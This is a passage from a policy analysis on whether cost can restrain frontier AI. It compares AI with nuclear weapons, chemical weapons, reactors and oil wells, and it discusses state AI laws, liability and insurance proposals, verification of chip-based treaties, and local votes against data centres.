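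| Retirement | $340 billion for the US arsenal of 1996 and its waste | $40–42 billion for the US stockpile | $0.5–1 billion per reactor | $20,000–180,000 per well | Almost nothing, but impossible once copies spread |
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Taxpayers | Customers and owners, with taxpayers covering waste delays | The owner, or the state if the owner has gone | Investors and customers, with victims bearing some of the harm |
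| Price trend | Rising | Disposal estimates rose about 25-fold | Rose in the United States, fell in South Korea | Plugging costs rising | Budgets rising, cost of a given capability falling |

Advanced AI differs most from nuclear weapons in its revenue and durability. A government saves money by scrapping a missile, while a developer that withdraws a popular model saves the cost of running it but loses the revenue it earned. Ukraine's warheads would have become useless without Russian technicians, but stored model weights do not wear out.

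Destroying chemical weapons was expensive, which was a reason to delay it, whereas a developer can delete an old AI model for almost nothing. But inspectors can't confirm that the last copy of a model is gone in the way they could when workers in Kentucky destroyed the last rocket in the American chemical weapons stockpile.

Nuclear power is a closer match for AI developers' spending, because both industries pay heavily up front for equipment that must then earn the money back. But a reactor that opens four years late costs more and still produces the same electricity, while a model released four years late would be obsolete. Blocking one AI developer would also do much less to keep AI expensive than blocking reactors can do for nuclear power, because other developers would keep finding cheaper methods.

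Oil wells are the best parallel for owners who can't pay for the damage they cause. The parallel fails when the owner disappears, because an abandoned well stays where it is and the state can find and plug it, though at some expense.

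## Whether AI's costs could support limits on it

Frontier developers expect to earn back the tens of billions of dollars they spend each year, so their costs alone are unlikely to make them stop, but others could still use cost to limit AI. Regulators can impose expensive requirements, courts and insurers can charge developers for the harm they risk, rival states can agree to stop outspending each other, and towns can refuse to host data centers.

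### Laws that add duties

Three American states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027. All three require developers to publish information about their safety procedures and report serious incidents to the state, according to KPMG. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Illinois will also require large developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028.

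The federal government has relied on voluntary promises. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know the standards.

Nobody has a good estimate of what such duties cost. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* says that AI laws could cost billions of dollars across the economy, but it also calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". It describes asking ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to comply with a privacy rule and a federal Bureau of Industry and Security rule, but not with the frontier AI laws.

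Even a generous guess at the cost of complying with all three state laws is small compared with a leading developer's budget. If a company employed 100 people full-time on compliance, at $500,000 each, and paid auditors another $50 million, it would spend $100 million a year. That is slightly less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in an average day in the third quarter of 2026, and about 0.2% of what Anthropic spends on compute and staff in a year.

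The fines are even smaller. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, while New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Anthropic spends $1 million on compute about every 13 minutes.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher predecessor to SB 53 by the same senator, and convened a working group to design an alternative (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). SB 1047 would have tied fines for the most serious violations to the cost of the compute used in training, up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a $540 million training run, the first fine could have reached $54 million. An analysis for the California Legislature described SB 53 as "extremely light-touch".

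The best argument for these laws is that information can lead to larger costs later. An incident report might prompt a lawsuit or worry a big customer, and an auditor might find that a developer has broken its own published rules. If the developer then held back a new model for a month, it could lose far more than it spends on compliance. Anthropic's revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026, so a model responsible for a tenth of that would earn about $270 million a month. But SB 53 does not require developers to get the state's permission to release a model. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent" and argues that developers should have to demonstrate that their safety measures work.

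The laws may also miss some important models. New York originally defined large developers by how much they spent on training but now uses annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Both New York and California still define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer. A company that has trained one model above this threshold is still a frontier developer, but duties that apply only to frontier models may not cover its other models. As training methods improve, models below the threshold will become more capable.

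So far these duties mainly inform the public. They fit the view that governments pay whatever they think security requires, if that view is extended to companies competing with commercial rivals. A developer that considers it essential to stay ahead will not slow down to save 0.2% of its budget.

### Damages for near misses

A lawsuit could cost a developer much more than an audit, but no more than the developer owns. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes a way around this limit, known as the judgment-proof problem, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, Weil wants courts to add punitive damages, so that the developer pays for the risk of catastrophe while it still has money.

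A simplified formula for the extra damages is

P = (H − A) / n

where H is the harm a catastrophe would do, A is the most the developer could pay, and n is the number of near misses one would expect for every catastrophe. If H is $1 trillion, A is $100 billion and n is 100, each near miss should cost the developer an extra $9 billion.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year. Under ordinary liability, the developer expects to pay $10 million a year, because it can lose at most $100 billion. With the extra damages, it expects to pay $100 million a year, which is the full expected harm. A precaution that costs $40 million a year and halves the risk of both catastrophes and near misses would save the developer $5 million a year under ordinary liability and $50 million with the extra damages, so the developer would buy it only if the extra damages applied.

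American courts would have to change their practice considerably to do this. They normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, a requirement Weil would drop. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards much above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, although courts can also consider harm that might have happened. If the near miss did $10 million of actual damage, $9 billion in punitive damages would be 900 times that amount. A judge would also need an estimate of n for a kind of catastrophe that has never occurred.

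The proposal also depends on near misses happening before a catastrophe, because otherwise no court will have had a chance to charge for the risk. A start-up or a thief running a copied model could not pay $9 billion in any case, which is one reason Weil also favours compulsory insurance.

### Insurers that don't want the risk

Private insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, not those that develop it, but developers also have trouble buying enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had at most $300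 million of insurance for new AI risks, a thirtieth of the $9 billion award described above.

Michigan's insurers could base a fuel tank's premium on its age and design because they had records of thousands of leaks. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes. An insurer that can't estimate a risk will probably refuse to cover it or charge everyone about the same, and neither gives developers a reason to be careful.

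In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes that the government promise to cover catastrophic losses and charge every developer a compulsory fee based on risk. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risk in surveys designed to reward honest answers. The government would spend the fees on safety research. Developers would owe the fee every year whether or not anything went wrong, so the proposal avoids the main weakness of Weil's plan.

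How much restraint this would produce depends almost entirely on the experts. The table compares the break-even fee for a $1 trillion catastrophe with compute spending of $40 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's current level.

| Chance of catastrophe per year | Yearly fee | Share of compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | 0.025% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | 0.25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 2.5% |
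| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 25% |

The fees in the table range from one a developer would hardly notice, at the top, to one that would change its plans, at the bottom. Serious people's estimates of AI risk vary even more widely than these fees. Developers would have a strong interest in low estimates, and a government that wanted to help its own industry might accept them. Michigan's state fund for fuel tanks became insolvent after charging too little.

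Liability and insurance are the clearest application of the view that costs restrain the use of a technology only when its owner must pay them. Evidence from Texas wells and Michigan tanks suggests that they work when someone can price the risk and find the owner. With AI, pricing the risk of catastrophe is largely guesswork, and copied models may have no owner to find.

### Agreements between states

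Two governments racing to build more powerful AI might both gain from a limit. Each would have to check that the other was keeping to it, which is difficult for a technology with civilian uses. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and used two variables to explain this difficulty.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how a state develops and deploys it, and how quickly the state could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and they learn more about the rest of the armed forces and the economy when integration is high, which worsens the trade-off between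 transparency and security in Coe and Vaynman's bargaining model.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for treaties | Warships and aircraft: treaties that rely on spying or limited inspections |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons, drones and cyber weapons: the "dead zone", with hardly any treaties |

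States accept inspectors in their nuclear plants partly because the inspectors learn little there about the rest of the armed forces. They could learn more from inspecting satellites. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the Space Shuttle. The Americans regarded the Shuttle as civilian but struggled to find a way to prove it. In the 1980s, American officials thought a ban would need inspections, but they would not let Soviet inspectors near their satellites.

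Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone because the same model can write advertisements or plan an attack, and inspectors who looked inside it might learn commercial and military secrets. They suggest that states regulate how others use AI instead of which AI systems others have. But a state can then respond only after the damage is done.

### What inspecting data centres might cost

A treaty could avoid having to recognise military AI by limiting all very large training runs, including civilian ones. Inspectors would then need to track large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, proposed building a feature into each chip, such as a tamper-evident log, to help verify how its owner had used it. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips.

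Baker estimated the burden of these inspections and compared it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

| | Nuclear inspections | AI inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 2,900 inspections a year | 100–1,000 large data centres, not all with advanced chips |
| Items examined per year | About 165,000 | 58,000–580,000 chips |
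| Output lost to interruptions | 0.002% of the world economy | 0.006% of the world economy |

Baker concluded that the AI inspections would cost less than the nuclear ones or roughly the same, with "roughly the same" covering anything up to ten times as much. The IAEA spends about €150 million a year on inspections. Ten times that would be about 0.2% of the $740 billion that the four largest American technology companies planned to invest in 2026.

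Some of the assumptions are cautious, such as basing the sample sizes on 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than exist. Others are favourable, including that the rules would cover only training that needs at least 10,000 chips for a year, and that ordinary computer chips couldn't be used to get around them. The estimate also excludes the cost of adding the new features to chips and any loss of speed. Above all, engineers would have to invent secure ways to check a chip without exposing the owner's secrets.

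The threshold of 10,000 chips is the assumption most likely to fail. The number of chips inspectors must examine is

s = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

where p is the chance of catching a violation, M is the number of chips a violation requires and N is the number of chips in the world. Suppose that N is 20 million and inspectors want a 90% chance. If M is 10,000, they need to examine about 4,600 chips a year, which is easy. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 8,000 H100 chips for a year, so it would fall just below this threshold.

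If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, a dangerous model that takes 10,000 chips today would need only about 280 after two years. Inspectors would then have to examine about 166,000 chips, almost exactly the number of items the IAEA examines now. After three years they would have to examine about a million, and the chips a violator needed would fit in one room. Growth in the number of chips would add to the work. This supports the view that the cheapest technologies are the hardest to restrain, because an inspection system that is affordable today becomes expensive as the capability gets cheaper.

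Later work describes verification in more detail but doesn't solve this problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and four co-authors, 2025) describes six largely separate methods, including devices attached to chips and protection for whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat several at once, but many of the devices don't exist yet. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States rejected a proposal for verifying the biological weapons treaty because of concerns about proprietary information. AI companies have at least as much proprietary information to protect. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to allow more transparency if they come to see the risks as greater. That seems right, and it suggests that fear is more likely than savings to lead governments to accept inspections.

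### Whether states want to save the money

Governments need a reason to agree to limits on AI, and low inspection costs don't give them one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper first posted in December 2025, compares the incentives for restraint in AI with those for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It rates AI as less favourable to restraint on most of eight dimensions.

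| | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the owner | Limited, mainly military | High, mainly military | Extreme, military and economic |
| Effect on reputation | Strong taboo | Some stigma, some prestige | Prestige |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Partial | None |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | High at the frontier, lower for copying |

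The other four dimensions are how far military and economic motives coincide, how separable the uses are, how easily others can verify limits, and how much time governments have. Dasdan says that these ratings are one author's judgement. The dimensions don't include the cost of upkeep. This may be an oversight, but the earlier cases suggest that including it would rarely have changed the result.

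Dasdan considers whether waste alone could justify a deal. AI companies duplicate each other's research and bid up the pay of the same few experts, so they could save a lot by cooperating. But a deal would benefit everyone only if every participant preferred it to the race, and a company or country that expects to win may not. Dasdan also acknowledges that the race may be less hopeless than it looks, because other researchers have modelled it as one in which each side would hold back if it trusted the others to do so.

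The savings argument is also weaker for AI because private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI. A treaty that limits missiles saves governments money, but a government that agreed to limit frontier AI would save little of its own money and would give up tax revenue and growth. AI therefore gives less support than nuclear weapons to the view that upkeep costs push rivals towards limits. That view would apply better if governments took over most of the spending, or if developers' revenue collapsed and they asked for public money to continue.

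### Towns that refuse data centres

Local voters have done more to obstruct AI's expansion than any treaty. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio, and sided against the industry on 40 (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects. Including votes earlier in the year, the industry lost 46 of 47 (Greenwood 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*).

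Places that hold such votes are probably more hostile than average, but opposition is widespread. In an NBC exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. By early November, local governments in 45 states had more than 300 temporary bans in force (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*).

People objected mainly to the buildings' effects on their surroundings. Greenwood lists electricity and water use, noise, emissions and the cost of new infrastructure. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, also highlights anger over utility bills and pollution. Some voters resented the subsidies. Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres is projected to cost $3.3 billion, according to research cited by Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across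 the US, and They Lost*. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that fears about AI's effect on the economy also played a part.

The best argument that these votes could restrain AI is the amount of computing they could affect. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres have about 45% of planned American capacity. Texas alone has about a quarter of the planned AI construction, according to *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk’s plans* (Bickerton, 2026). The state's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised to stop approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. California's temporary condition on nuclear power has been in place for fifty years, so such a pause can last longer than intended.

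Most of the local bans are much weaker than that. Hunter finds that they most often last one year. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott halted permits in September, shortly before he lost the election to Hinojosa. *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking 2026) reports that an automatic system kept issuing construction permits for a month after the announcement. The state resumed approvals in November, and one of the first went to a $24 billion SpaceX project with its own gas-fired power station. Hill County, apparently the first Texas county to impose a ban, had replaced it with a checklist for developers in June after a lawsuit, according to *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit* (Goldenstein 2026).

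Developers can also build somewhere else. *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?* (Kump, 2026) describes how the planning commission in Boulder City, Nevada, voted 6 to 1 in May against a data centre on city land. In June the federal government approved one on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city. West Virginia has exempted certain data centres from local zoning and noise rules. Louisiana changed its zoning rules and offered a tax exemption, and Meta is now building a campus in a poor part of the state that will cost more than $50 billion.

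A town's restraint in refusing a data centre does not reduce the amount of AI in the country if the developer builds the same thing in the next county. The refusal reduces the total only if the new site is smaller, opens later or is so expensive that the developer gives up part of the project. Delay is the most likely of these, and it can be costly. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $15 billion a year to rent chips, so an owner whose chips had to wait a year for a building could lose a great deal.

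Higher electricity prices would matter much less, since power costs only about 1.4% of that rent. A developer can therefore afford to build new power lines and compensate the neighbours. Kump reports that OpenAI's new terms already commit the developer to paying for grid upgrades.

The votes partly support the view that costs restrain a technology only when its owner must pay them. Developers had left many of the costs to their neighbours, and the neighbours refused once they had a say. But if developers start paying, more towns will probably accept data centres. Most of the objections are about bills, water and noise, and a data centre that trains a dangerous model need not make more noise or use more water than one that trains a harmless model.
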